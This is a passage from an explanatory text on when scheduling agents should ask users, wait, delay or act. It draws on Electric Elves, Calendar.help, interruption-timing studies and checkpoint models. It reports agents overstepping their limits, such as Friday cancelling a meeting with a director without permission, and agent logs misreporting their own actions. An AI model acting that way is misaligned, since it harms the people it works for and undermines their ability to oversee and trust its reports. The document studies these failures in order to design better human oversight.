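The first term is what people have already lost. The bracketed part is what they lose afterwards, calculated as though it were d minutes earlier. If Dana's agent announces at 3:00 that the meeting will start at 3:15, people lose only as much from 3:00 to 3:05 as they would have from 2:45 to 2:50, when nobody was waiting in the room yet.

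### A worked example

Suppose Dana answers a question with probability 0.4 in any five-minute period. Her decision is worth 10 and her agent's is worth 2. Waiting costs 1 in the first period and 4 in the second, whether or not she answers during it. A delay costs 1 and reduces the second period's wait cost from 4 to 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
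|---|---|---|
| Act at once: A | 2 | 2 |
| Ask once, then act: H(5)A | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 − 1 | 4.2 |
| Ask twice, then act: H(5)H(5)A | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1.2 − 1 | 3.72 |
| Ask, delay, ask again, then act: H(5)DH(5)A | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3.2 − 1 | 4.92 |

If the agent reaches the second period, asking again is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 before costs. Without a delay, the wait cost of 4 reduces this to 1.2, which is less than the 2 the agent would get by acting. With a delay, subtracting 1 for the delay and 1 for waiting leaves 3.2. The second question is therefore worth asking only if the agent delays the meeting first.

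The best strategy depends on how much the agent's own decision is worth and how likely Dana is to reply. If the decision were worth between 5 and 7.5, the agent should ask once and then act. If it were worth more than 7.5, the agent should act without asking. The agent should also act immediately if the probability of a reply is below 0.125 per period. If the probability is between 0.125 and 0.25, it should ask once and then act. It should delay the meeting to ask again only if the probability is above 0.25.

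Now suppose that the agent's guess is worth −20, because the only actions it can find include cancelling on the director. Acting at once is worth −20, and asking once and then acting is worth −9. Asking, delaying and asking again is still worth −3, because there is a 36% chance that Dana answers neither question and the agent has to guess.

But instead of guessing, the agent could end with a default that does little harm, such as leaving the meeting at its new time and telling the others that Dana hasn't confirmed. If that default is worth 0, the strategy with the delay is worth 4.2. The safety of a time limit therefore depends on what the agent does when it expires. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group meeting because it guessed when its limit expired.

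### When to stop waiting

Scerri and colleagues derived some general conditions for choosing a strategy. The agent should eventually take control back from the user if the expected harm from waiting longer comes to exceed the benefit of getting the user's decision instead of its own.

If each minute of waiting does the same harm and the user's chance of replying never changes, an agent that was right to ask should go on waiting forever. It can't undo the harm of the minutes already spent, and the next minute is no more harmful and just as likely to bring an answer as the first. Taking control back makes sense when waiting becomes more harmful as time passes, or when a reply becomes less likely. Both seem likely for a meeting, since people get more annoyed the longer they sit in a room, and someone who hasn't answered in half an hour probably isn't looking at her phone.

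A delay is worth including when it is expected to reduce wait costs by more than its own cost. In the cases Scerri and colleagues plotted, this was most likely when the user had a moderate chance of replying. The extra time is wasted if she almost certainly won't reply, and unnecessary if she is about to reply anyway. The example with Dana shows the same pattern. Compared with asking once and then acting, the delay and second question add nothing when her probability of replying is 0.25, about 1.1 when it is 0.625, and nothing when she is certain to answer the first question.

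They also showed that any number of delays can be optimal, depending on the costs and probabilities. In practice, a third delay annoys people more than the first, which tends to keep the optimal number small.

Most decisions may not need an elaborate strategy. When Scerri and colleagues generated random situations with between 3 and 25 possible decision makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of them. If waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the best decision maker and not transfer it again. If waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually best to give that decision maker a brief chance to respond and then act. Longer sequences of transfers were most useful when the harm from waiting was between these extremes.

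In the Electric Elves model, waiting indefinitely for the user to answer was much worse than the alternatives. For a small meeting in which the user played an active part and was in the office, acting alone was worth 14.8, asking and then acting 41.9, and asking and waiting forever −277. When the user was away from the department, waiting forever was worth about −60 million. The ranking is believable, but that last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from assuming that the penalty for waiting rises exponentially, and no meeting is that important.

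The model also explains why the five-minute limit had seemed to work. H(5)A does well when the user's decision and the agent's are about equally good, as they are for many small meetings, but very badly when the user's decision is ten times better. The group might never have noticed this weakness if they had tested H(5)A only on routine meetings.

### The Markov decision process

Scerri and colleagues replaced the decision trees with a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a mathematical model of decisions made over time. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters.

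For a meeting, the state included the time relative to the start, the user's location, whether the user had replied, and what had happened to the meeting so far. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, mostly because the model divided time very finely. Friday could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend.

The reward was higher if the meeting took place, and higher again if the user was there. The model subtracted penalties for keeping people waiting, for rescheduling, and for contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a message to a phone than for a dialog box on a workstation. The rescheduling penalty depended on the number of attendees and the length of the delay. It was infinite from the fourth rescheduling onwards, so Friday could move the same meeting at most three times.

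A standard algorithm called value iteration then finds the best action for every state. It gives each state a rough value, updates that value using the states that could come next, and repeats the update until the values nearly stop changing. The result is a policy, a table that lists the best action for each state. Friday took the action listed for its current state. If the user moved or replied, the state changed, and Friday looked up the new one.

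Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of such a policy. If the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user still hasn't arrived when the meeting is due to start, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. The original time limit also had Friday act after a period without an answer, but here the action is a moderate one that leaves the user's other options open. (It also leaves the other attendees in the room for five minutes, which the model must have judged cheaper than moving the meeting too early.)

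Looking ahead in this way avoids the 50 short delays, because the policy accounts for what each delay is likely to lead to, and a single long delay has a higher expected utility than a string of short ones. Wrongly cancelling on the director now carries a large penalty, so Friday asks first. Users could also add rules that forbade particular actions, whatever the model calculated.

The model treated a user's reply as correct, so if someone asked for a 15-minute delay, it predicted that they would arrive on time for the new start. This simplification matters for Dana, who doesn't know when the doctor will let her go. A more careful model would treat her reply as more reliable than the agent's guess but still uncertain.

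Friday didn't need a full policy for every task. For example, it had to decide when to stop taking bids in the weekly auction that picked a speaker. The group used an MDP for this too, until they noticed that the stakes and the pattern of bids hardly changed from week to week. They replaced the general code with three lines that gave people time to decide and then let the agent choose. On records of past auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within a few hours of each other. Rescheduling needed a full policy because the stakes and the user's chance of replying varied so much.

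### What happened in the deployment

Over the seven months, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because somebody was travelling. Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself.

Chalupsky and colleagues give different totals for the same project. They report that the group rescheduled 285 of 1,128 monitored meetings, with Friday making 230 of the changes and people making 55. They also say the project usually had nine users. The two papers may have counted meetings differently, for instance if only one included each attendee's copy. By both counts, the agents did much of the rescheduling and people still stepped in regularly.

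None of the four failures happened again after the MDP replaced the trees. Scerri and colleagues say that Friday's remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members rarely emailed to say they were running late, because Friday did it for them. But some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late.

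### Why Friday asked most when delays had a middling cost

Scerri and colleagues also varied the penalties in the model and counted the states in which Friday would ask under the resulting policy. As the penalty for delay rose, the number of these states increased at first, but past a certain point it fell.

When delaying a meeting would cause little disruption, Friday can delay it, because a wrong decision would do hardly any harm. When a delay would be very disruptive, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't delay the meeting, and it tells the others that the user won't be there. In between, either choice could be right, so it is worth getting the user's answer.

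This fits the earlier point about the value of information. In Dana's example, only the harm from a wrongful cancellation increased, which widened the range of probabilities in which her agent should ask. Here, delaying becomes more harmful even when it is the right thing to do, so eventually it isn't worth doing, whatever the user would say.

The number of questions also rose and then fell as the model's penalty for keeping colleagues waiting increased. This time it fell because waiting for a reply that might not come was penalized too heavily, not because Friday's own decisions had become more reliable. An agent might therefore act alone because it is confident or because it is out of time, and a user looking at the result can't tell which. Dana would probably want to know, since she should check decisions made for lack of time much more carefully.

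Most of the policies changed little when Scerri and colleagues slightly adjusted the values they had chosen, which is reassuring because those values were estimates. The exception was the value the model gave to a meeting that went ahead without the user. Over much of its range, small changes in this value led to large changes in what Friday did, although the value used in the deployment was in a stable region. A designer who sets this value by hand for another office might choose one in an unstable region.

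### How much the deployment proves

Electric Elves is good evidence that waiting indefinitely and acting after a fixed time limit can both fail badly in a real office. The group had four serious failures, and one is enough to show that a design can fail.

The evidence that the MDP solved the problem is weaker. The users belonged to the research group that built the system, so they understood what Friday was doing and had reasons to put up with it. Tambe and Pynadath, whose agents caused three of the failures, were among the system's designers. Nobody ran the trees and the MDP side by side on similar meetings, or compared either with a simple rule such as "ask, then delay once by 15 minutes, and never cancel". That rule would have avoided all the failures involving meetings, and would quite possibly have done nearly as well as the 2,800-state MDP.

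The absence of repeated failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. The 50 delays couldn't have happened again, because the model ruled out a fourth. The other failures were serious mistakes, which are rare. An agent that made one in every 230 meetings would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 700 without any. That rate would be intolerable for somebody with ten meetings a week, who would face a mistake such as a cancelled meeting with the director about twice a year.

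The model has a little support from outside the project. In 2001, Goodrich and colleagues tested remotely operated robots and found that those with more autonomy performed better when their operators neglected them. Scerri and colleagues later described each of the robots' control systems as a strategy, and their model produced curves of roughly the same shape as the measured ones. But they already knew the results, so the match shows that the model can describe another setting, not that it would have predicted those results.

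### When the agent is wrong about where the user is

Friday sometimes made a mistake before it chose an action. It classified a user who was reading papers as absent, because one of its main signs of presence was computer activity, and reading a printed page doesn't produce any.

An MDP cannot handle this well because it assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. If Friday's sensors indicated that the user was out of the office, the policy supplied the best action for that state, which could be the wrong action if the sensors were mistaken.

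In *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005) proposed using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for assistants that reschedule meetings. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities with each new observation, and uses them all to choose its action.

For example, suppose that on an ordinary day Dana's agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she is in her office. Her keyboard then goes unused for ten minutes. This always happens when she is out, and it happens 40% of the time when she is in, because she also reads and makes phone calls. The probability that she is in her office falls to

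(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

An agent that has to pick one state would treat her as absent. An agent using the POMDP would still allow for a 29% chance that she is at her desk. It might put a question on her screen, which has almost no downside if she is out and could get an answer if she is in. It might even ask mainly to find out whether she is there.

This is difficult because it takes so much computing. With 2,800 states, an MDP policy is a table with 2,800 entries, but a POMDP policy has to cover every possible combination of probabilities over those states, and there are infinitely many. Varakantham (2007) explains in *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains* that exact methods couldn't solve large problems, while the faster approximate methods gave no useful guarantee of the quality of their answers.

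He left out combinations that can't occur. Someone who is in one place now is very unlikely to be five miles away five seconds later, so the agent doesn't need a plan for suddenly becoming sure that she is. Varakantham and colleagues report that limits of this kind made two of the fastest exact methods about ten times faster. This made POMDPs more practical for assistants, but faster calculation doesn't show that people's meetings go any better. The agent would also still need the probabilities, such as how often Dana sits at her desk without typing.

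Tambe later returned to the project with other colleagues in *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008). They drew lessons about privacy and social norms as well as autonomy, so calculating when to ask or wait was only part of what they thought needed work.

### Sending the decision to somebody else

So far, either Dana or her agent has made the decision, but in the model a strategy can include anyone who is able to decide. An executive's agent could ask a human secretary. Most people don't have a secretary, but a company can hire workers and share them among many users.

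Microsoft Research built a system of this kind. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes an assistant called Cal that people copied into their emails when they wanted to arrange a meeting. Cal emailed the other person some possible times, followed up if necessary, and sent the invitation.

Cal handled emailed requests in three tiers. Software handled a small step, such as working out how long a meeting should last, if its confidence was high enough. Otherwise the step went to a paid worker who saw only the information needed for it. If that worker couldn't answer, or something unexpected happened, the whole request went to a worker with scheduling expertise, who read the correspondence and decided what to do next. In the trials, the same people filled both worker roles, and the software did rather little.

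The last field trial ran from April to August 2016 at a large technology company. Its 178 participants asked Cal to schedule 1,894 meetings, and Cal scheduled 1,626 of them. An expert had to step in on 61% of the requests. Those requests took an average of 19.3 minutes of work each, compared with 2.6 minutes for the rest.

In 26% of the cases that needed an expert, Cal had run out of time waiting for an attendee to answer. A larger share, 32%, involved too many replies or unexpected ones. Cal sent a reminder before giving up, and Cranshaw and colleagues estimate that this brought in another 15% to 22% of responses. They expected a second reminder to add only 5% to 7%. Some people never answer, however many reminders they get, and 14% of all requests ended that way.

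The team therefore designed a sequence that ended without using a worker's time. After two unanswered reminders, Cal would warn the organizer that it was about to cancel the request, then cancel it unless the organizer stepped in. This transfer-of-control strategy ends in a fairly harmless default, because the meeting isn't on anyone's calendar yet. For Dana's 3 pm meeting, cancelling is about the worst default the agent could have. Whether an action is a safe default depends on what people have already arranged around it.

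Reminders can also annoy people. A job candidate complained to a recruiter that Cal was pushy, and the recruiter had to smooth things over. In response, the team limited follow-up messages to business hours. An agent that asks Dana every five minutes would have the same problem, which the worked example above ignores because it assigns no penalty to the second question.

A paid worker is most useful when the agent's own guess is dangerous. Return to the example in which that guess is worth −20, so that the best plan was to ask Dana, delay the meeting, ask again and finish with a harmless default, for an expected utility of 4.2. Suppose that a worker always answers within five minutes and that the worker's decision is worth 6 after subtracting the pay. If the agent asks Dana once, delays the meeting and then passes the decision to the worker, the expected utility is

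0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (6 − 1 − 1) − 1 = 5.4

The worker improves on the earlier plan as long as the decision is worth more than 4. That seems plausible if the decision requires only common sense, such as realizing that nobody should cancel on a director without permission. It is less plausible if the decision depends on something only Dana knows. A worker who can see the meeting on her calendar wouldn't know that she had called a colleague from the waiting room and settled the matter.

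Speed may be a bigger obstacle. Cal usually had days to arrange a meeting, while Dana's agent has half an hour. If an expert started on her case as soon as the agent stopped waiting for her reply at 2:40, and took the average 19 minutes, the answer would arrive at 2:59.

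## When and how often to interrupt

An agent can ask a useful question at a bad time. Suppose Dana's phone buzzes at 2:32, while her doctor is explaining a test result, with the message "Move your 3 pm to 3:30?" The agent guessed correctly that she wants the meeting moved, but the interruption made her miss half of what the doctor said. She would have preferred to be asked five minutes later.

The harm from an interruption is therefore separate from the harm of a wrong action. A question disrupts Dana even if the agent is right, and how much depends on what she is doing when her phone buzzes. The harm from moving the wrong meeting depends on the meeting, and it occurs even if the agent never interrupts her. The earlier calculations used a fixed penalty of 0.15 or 0.2 for each question. In practice the penalty changes from minute to minute, so an agent can often reduce it by waiting.

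People do seem to judge timing separately from quality. When Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, put scenarios to 30 people, they often rejected help that competed with what they were already doing. They accepted help that the agent prepared while they slept, even when the result needed correcting. (They were judging scenarios, though, and might react differently to an agent they lived with.)

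### Waiting until the user has read the message

LookOut had to delay its offer until the user had read the email, but not for so long that she started scheduling by hand. To find the right delay, Horvitz recorded how long several users looked at a message before they opened the scheduling tool themselves. The preferred delay followed an S-shaped curve as messages got longer, rising slowly for short messages, steeply for medium ones, and then levelling off. In the sample data from one user, the messages ran to about 2,500 characters and the delays stayed within ten seconds. The delay may level off because people stop reading a long email once they have found the date.

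LookOut came with a default curve, but it could also learn a personal one from the user's message lengths and reading times, or the user could set a fixed delay. After asking a question, it waited longer for an answer if the user probably wanted the help or said "hmmm".

A message's length only roughly predicts how much time someone needs with it, and Horvitz also planned to study the effect of ambiguous dates. LookOut never became a product (Mutlu, *AI as Design Material*), so the curve was never tested on the general public.

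Newer agents can make the mistake that Horvitz designed the curve to prevent. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a language model plays the user of an assistant. In one example, the simulated user sees a cut-off notification about a new email, and the assistant immediately proposes a meeting based on it. The user ignores the proposal and opens the email to see what it says. The researchers count this separately from a rejection and treat it as a sign of bad timing, because the user would have been more likely to accept the same proposal after reading the email.

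### Learning when somebody is busy

*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) described a program that learned when its user was busy, whether or not they were reading email. During training, a small window appeared at random times, and the user clicked "Busy" or "Not Busy". The program also logged typing, window switches, calendar entries, nearby conversation and location. It used this data to build a Bayesian network, a model of how such observations change the probability that the user is busy.

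Users could also put a price on interruptions by stating what they would pay to avoid one. The expected interruption cost is the average of these prices, weighted by how likely the user is to be in each state:

expected interruption cost = P(busy) × C(busy) + P(free) × C(free)

If Dana would pay $1 to avoid a buzz during the examination and nothing to avoid one in the waiting room, and there is a 70% chance that she is in the examination, the expected cost of a buzz is 70 cents.

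Four people at Microsoft trained the program for several weeks. It correctly predicted between 70% and 87% of the answers the researchers had set aside for testing. The two people with the most accurate models supplied 1,449 and 2,365 training cases, and the other two supplied 470 and 789. More training may have helped, but four people with different jobs are too few to tell. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how often each person was busy, because a program that always answers "busy" is 70% accurate for somebody who is busy 70% of the time.

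The participants found the training questions "somewhat annoying", a drawback in a program meant to reduce annoyance. Most of the program's signals also came from a desktop computer, so they would be no use to Dana's agent while she is at the clinic. It would have to rely on her calendar, her location and whether she has just unlocked her phone.

### Holding an alert until a free moment

Under *bounded deferral*, the agent holds an alert until the user is free or a time limit runs out, then sends it. This works best if people are rarely busy for long. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, by Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, examined 4,803 busy periods among 113 colleagues over three working days and found that they lasted 43 seconds on average. The users had defined "busy" themselves, with rules based on which program they were using and whether anyone was talking nearby.

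The researchers reasoned that alerts would wait for less time than this, since an alert can arrive partway through a busy period. But an alert that arrives at random is more likely to fall in a long period than in a short one. Because the lengths of the periods had a standard deviation of 52 seconds, the average wait is about 53 seconds, which is still short enough for most messages.

They also compared a week of two people's email with records of when each person was busy. Holding every alert for up to four minutes would have cut the number arriving at busy times from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to 0 for the other. This was a calculation from past records, so it can't show whether either person would have got more done.

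Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how long the time limit should be. Let c be the interruption cost, f(t) the loss if the user sees the alert t minutes late, and λ the rate at which a busy user becomes free. If λ is constant, the probability that she is still busy after t minutes is e^(−λt). The expected cost of setting the limit at t is

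W(t) = [c + f(t)] × e^(−λt) + ∫₀ᵗ λe^(−λs) f(s) ds

The first part covers the case where she is busy the whole time, so she gets the alert late and it interrupts her anyway. The integral covers the cases where she becomes free sooner and loses only from the delay. Differentiating gives

W′(t) = e^(−λt) × [f′(t) − λc]

so the agent should keep waiting as long as

f′(t) < λc

The left side is the loss from waiting another minute. The right side is the chance that she becomes free in that minute, multiplied by the interruption cost she would then avoid. If the left side is never larger, the agent should wait until she is free, however long that takes. Otherwise, the natural time limit is the point when the left side becomes larger. But if the loss eventually stops growing, perhaps because the message is out of date, the agent must also check whether interrupting at the limit is better than never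 interrupting.

As an invented example, suppose that interrupting Dana while she is with the doctor does 6 units of harm, and that she has about a 5% chance of becoming free in any minute, so λc is 0.3. Until 2:45, each minute of delay loses only 0.1, because nobody has left their desk. From 2:45 to 3:00, each minute loses 1, because the others are making arrangements around a meeting that may not happen. After 3:00 it is too late to ask, so further delay loses nothing more. The time limit is therefore 2:45, when the loss per minute rises above 0.3.

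| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Interrupts at 2:30 | 6.0 |
| Waits until she is free, or 2:45 at the latest | 3.9 |
| Waits until she is free, or 3:00 at the latest | 7.4 |
| Waits until she is free, however long it takes | 6.0 |

With the 2:45 limit, there is a 53% chance that the agent never has to interrupt her. For example, if she unlocks her phone at 2:38, it can ask her then.

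The calculation assumes Dana sees the alert as soon as the agent sends it. If her phone is in her bag and she usually takes ten minutes to notice a message, the agent should send it at about 2:35. The calculation also assumes her chance of becoming free stays constant. A long wait may mean the clinic is running far behind, in which case λ falls as time passes and the agent may need to interrupt sooner.

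### False alarms and missed requests

Designers often assume that users mind false alarms more than missed opportunities to help. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested this with a scheduling assistant in a mock Outlook inbox. The assistant highlighted sentences that looked like meeting requests. Clicking a highlight brought up a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar, with the date and time filled in.

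Each participant dealt with 20 emails using one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right about ten emails, but one raised eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other raised two false alarms and missed eight requests.

The 325 participants in the analysis preferred the version with many false alarms to the version with many misses, although the researchers had expected the opposite. On a seven-point scale of acceptance, which combined questions such as whether people would use the assistant and recommend it, the first scored 5.65 and the second 5.12. People also thought the version with many false alarms was about 13 percentage points more accurate, but the two were equally accurate.

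Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this is because false alarms were easy to deal with. Users could ignore an unwanted highlight, but a missed request meant reading more carefully and entering the meeting by hand. However, the group with many misses may also have been reacting partly to a busier inbox, which contained 13 real requests, compared with 7 for the group with many false alarms.

Warning people about mistakes increased acceptance of the disappointing version of the assistant, which missed many requests. Some participants first saw the 50% accuracy figure, examples of the assistant's decisions, or a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections. Acceptance of that version averaged 5.23 with one of these introductions and 4.56 without. The introductions made no significant difference to acceptance of the other version.

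None of this shows that people would accept the same detector if it booked meetings instead of highlighting sentences, because its mistakes could do much more harm. Suppose ignoring a wrong highlight takes two seconds and a correct one saves 30 seconds of work. By the earlier formula, harm ÷ (harm + benefit), the assistant should highlight a sentence whenever the probability of a real request is above 2 ÷ 32, or about 6%. A mistaken booking sends invitations to other people and blocks time in their calendars. If that takes ten minutes to sort out and the benefit is still 30 seconds, the threshold rises to 600 ÷ 630, or about 95%.

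A question sent to Dana's phone is in between. It doesn't change anyone's calendar, but a buzz during an examination is much harder to ignore than a highlight in an email she is already reading.

### Unprompted offers from language models

Some recent evidence from real users comes from programmers, whose tools can record how they respond to each offer of help. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional developers an assistant that offered to improve their code during five days of normal work. It made 229 offers, and the developers opened a little under half.

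Developers' responses depended on when the assistant offered help. They opened 52% of offers that followed a commit, when a programmer saves finished work to the project's history. After declining an edit the assistant had suggested, they opened 31% of its offers of more help and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement". When the assistant offered help because a request was ambiguous, they opened 46% of the offers, dismissed 23% and ignored 31%.

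Timing may not explain all of this, because the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work. After a declined edit, it offered more help with something the developer had just turned down, which might be unwelcome at any time. Opening an offer also doesn't mean the developer found it useful, and only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable. Active use fell from 18 computers on the first day to 8 on the fifth. The rate at which people opened offers stayed steady, but perhaps only because those who disliked the offers had stopped using the tool.

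*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) came closer to isolating timing. For two months, nine developers used a tool that suggested code as they typed. At first it made a suggestion after every keystroke, and the developers accepted 4.9% of the suggestions. It then waited for a fixed pause of between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, and acceptance rose to 15.4%. Finally, it adjusted the pause according to how many suggestions the developer had recently accepted and whether they seemed to be writing code or debugging it, and acceptance reached 18.6%.

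The share of suggestions that developers rejected within 0.3 seconds, too fast to have read them, fell from 8.3% with no pause to 1.1% with a simple pause and 0.3% with an adjusted one, so most of the improvement came from the simple pause. The evidence that adjusting the pause helped further is weak, because the phases ran one after another and the statistical test treated thousands of suggestions from nine people as if they were independent. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't mean the developers got more help, since a tool can raise the rate just by making fewer bad suggestions.

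A pause of about a second suits somebody who is typing, but it wouldn't help Dana. When judging timing, the writers in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) cared less about which event had triggered a suggestion than about whether it fitted what they were trying to do at that moment, and this applies beyond writing. They also found suggestions less intrusive when these appeared at the edge of the screen and faded if ignored. A scheduling assistant could present routine suggestions this way, but a question about a meeting in 20 minutes shouldn't disappear before it's seen.

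Simulated tests cover more situations but don't measure how much interruptions annoy people. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could remember a future task and do it at the right time, such as sharing slides once somebody has approved them. With no added memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a miss rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. One existing memory system cut the miss rate to 36% but raised the false-alarm rate to 36%, which suggests that remembering a task can make an agent more likely to do it too early. The researchers' own system, which decided separately whether it was time to act, reduced the miss rate to 25% and the false-alarm rate to 10%.

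Training can also teach a model to keep quiet. *DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025) used artificial group discussions to teach a small model when to join in. The model stayed silent in 96.6% of the moments when it should have, up from 81.7%. If Dana's agent had 200 such moments in a day, its needless interruptions would fall from about 37 to 7. But a model that never spoke would score 100% on this measure, so the result doesn't show whether the trained model spoke up when needed.

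Simulations may also underestimate how much people mind. In Oh and colleagues' scenarios, people's trust dropped sharply after an agent misjudged just once how far to go on its own, even if the task turned out well. Language models acting as judges were much less sensitive to this and mostly based their trust scores on how well the agent had done the task. Real users could therefore find an assistant presumptuous if it was tuned to please simulated ones.

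### Whether a better assistant asks less

On a fixed set of tasks, an agent should need to ask fewer questions as its judgment improves, because fewer of its probability estimates will fall in the range where asking is best. The total number of questions may not fall, though, because people tend to give a better agent harder work. Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, according to the Anthropic figures mentioned earlier.

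A drop in the number of questions doesn't by itself show that an agent has improved, because an agent that becomes overconfident also asks less. Its mistakes may be hard to spot because, as Kaur and colleagues point out, acting early can change a situation so that the evidence of a mistake disappears. If the agent moves the meeting to 3:30 and everyone turns up at 3:30, nobody learns that Dana could have made it by 3:00.

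A better test is for the agent to ask Dana afterwards about a small sample of the decisions it makes alone, perhaps 5 in every 100, to check whether it was right. These questions can wait until she is free. If she often disagrees, the agent has started acting alone too soon. That might do lasting harm, because Oh and colleagues found that trust didn't necessarily recover when an agent went back to behaving as people wanted. Dana loses only a few seconds to a needless question, but after a presumptuous action she may make the agent ask about everything.

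If the agent rarely asks, the user may also stop paying attention. Suppose it handles Dana's calendar for six weeks without needing her, and she gets used to swiping its messages away. When it asks about the director's flight in the seventh week, she may swipe that away too. Since the agent now asks only about difficult cases, a question she misses is likely to matter more than the routine ones it used to send.

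The closest evidence is about email. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found that about a quarter of email alerts made people switch to their email immediately. When participants turned alerts off, some checked their email more often and others less. Some of Dana's colleagues might therefore check a quiet agent more often, while others forget about it. Forgetting seems more likely with an agent than with email, because people know that email keeps arriving but may assume that a quiet agent is working properly. None of these studies varied how often an agent asked questions, so the size of the risk is unknown.

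Sending Dana extra questions to keep her alert would probably make her less attentive, since people who get too many requests stop reading them. It seems better to make the rare question stand out from routine messages and include everything she needs to answer it, as in "Your director flies at 5. Move the 3 pm to 3:30, or start without you?" The agent could also send a short summary of its changes at a quiet time each day, so that she has some context when a question arrives.

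## Checking an agent's work during a long task

Suppose Dana asks her agent to set up a planning meeting for six people. The agent has to find a time, book a room and send the invitations. If it misreads the director's calendar and picks an hour when he is away, it will book a room and invite everyone for that hour. The meeting will be useless even if the agent does both of those steps correctly.

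Horvitz's rule applies to one decision at a time, so it can fail to account for the risk that builds up over a long task. In the earlier example, Dana's agent acted alone whenever it was more than about 84% sure. On a ten-step task where it is 95% sure of every step, it would never ask her. But if its confidence is accurate and its mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that it gets at least one step wrong, and it may then have to redo all the later work that depends on that step.

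A *checkpoint* is a point in a multi-step task where the agent pauses so the user can check its work. Pausing after every step would save Dana little of the work of arranging the meeting herself, but if the agent pauses only at the end, she may find that it went wrong at the start.

### How people look for mistakes

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where the checkpoints should go. They first watched eight people supervise Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use, three agents that operate websites and other software. Each person supervised five tasks: planning a trip, buying pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image, and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of their first task and only the final result of the others.

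Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. But one also said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. The most common error was that the agent's report didn't match what it had done. For example, one log recorded a click on July 4th when the screen showed July 9th. A scheduling assistant could easily make the same mistake, and a user who read only the log would miss it.

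People mostly dealt with errors in the same way. They *confirmed* whether the result was right by comparing the final screen with what they expected. If it looked wrong, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They *corrected* that step by telling the agent what to do instead, then waited while the agent *redid* it and everything after it. People reached confirmation in all 40 trials, diagnosis in 35 and correction in 33.

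In five trials, people failed to identify an error. Two of these trials involved hotels. The agent had sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it wasn't clear that this was wrong. It's often just as unclear whether a meeting time is wrong. All six people may be free at 5 pm on Friday even though none of them wants to meet then.

### The formula

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that places checkpoints to minimize the user's expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the agent is considering a pause after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

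T(i, j) = C(j) + P(no error by j) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + T\*(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j.

- **C(j)** is the time the user takes to confirm the work at step j.
- **T\*(j)** is the expected time still to come after step j, if the agent places all its later checkpoints as well as possible.
- **D** is the time she takes to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m, one by one, until she finds the first mistake.
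- **F** is the time she takes to explain the correction.
- **R** is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.

The probability of no error from step i + 1 to step j is the product of those steps' accuracies. The probability that the first error comes at step m is the product of the accuracies of the steps before it, times the probability that step m goes wrong. After a correction, the user knows that the steps up to m − 1 are right, so the task resumes from there.

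The algorithm starts from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each step. It can ignore F, because the user has to explain every mistake no matter when she finds it. The formula also leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time wherever the checkpoints are.

### Dana's planning meeting

Suppose Dana takes 10 seconds to confirm the work so far and 5 seconds to inspect a single step, and the agent takes 60 seconds to redo any step. Finding a time for six people is the hard part, and the agent gets it wrong 20% of the time. It gets the room wrong 5% of the time, and the invitations 5% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

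If Dana checks the time as soon as the agent has picked it, and checks again at the end, the last two steps have an expected cost of 21.3 seconds. The total is then

T = 10 + 0.8 × 21.3 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + T)

which gives T = 50.1 seconds. T appears on both sides because an error in the first step sends the agent back to the start.

The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming Dana keeps the same checkpoints after a correction. The last column is for a better agent, which has a 5% chance of getting the time wrong and a 1% chance of getting each of the other two steps wrong.

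| When Dana checks | Expected seconds, weaker agent | Expected seconds, better agent |
|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 70.5 | 22.5 |
| After the time is chosen, and at the end | 50.1 | 26.1 |
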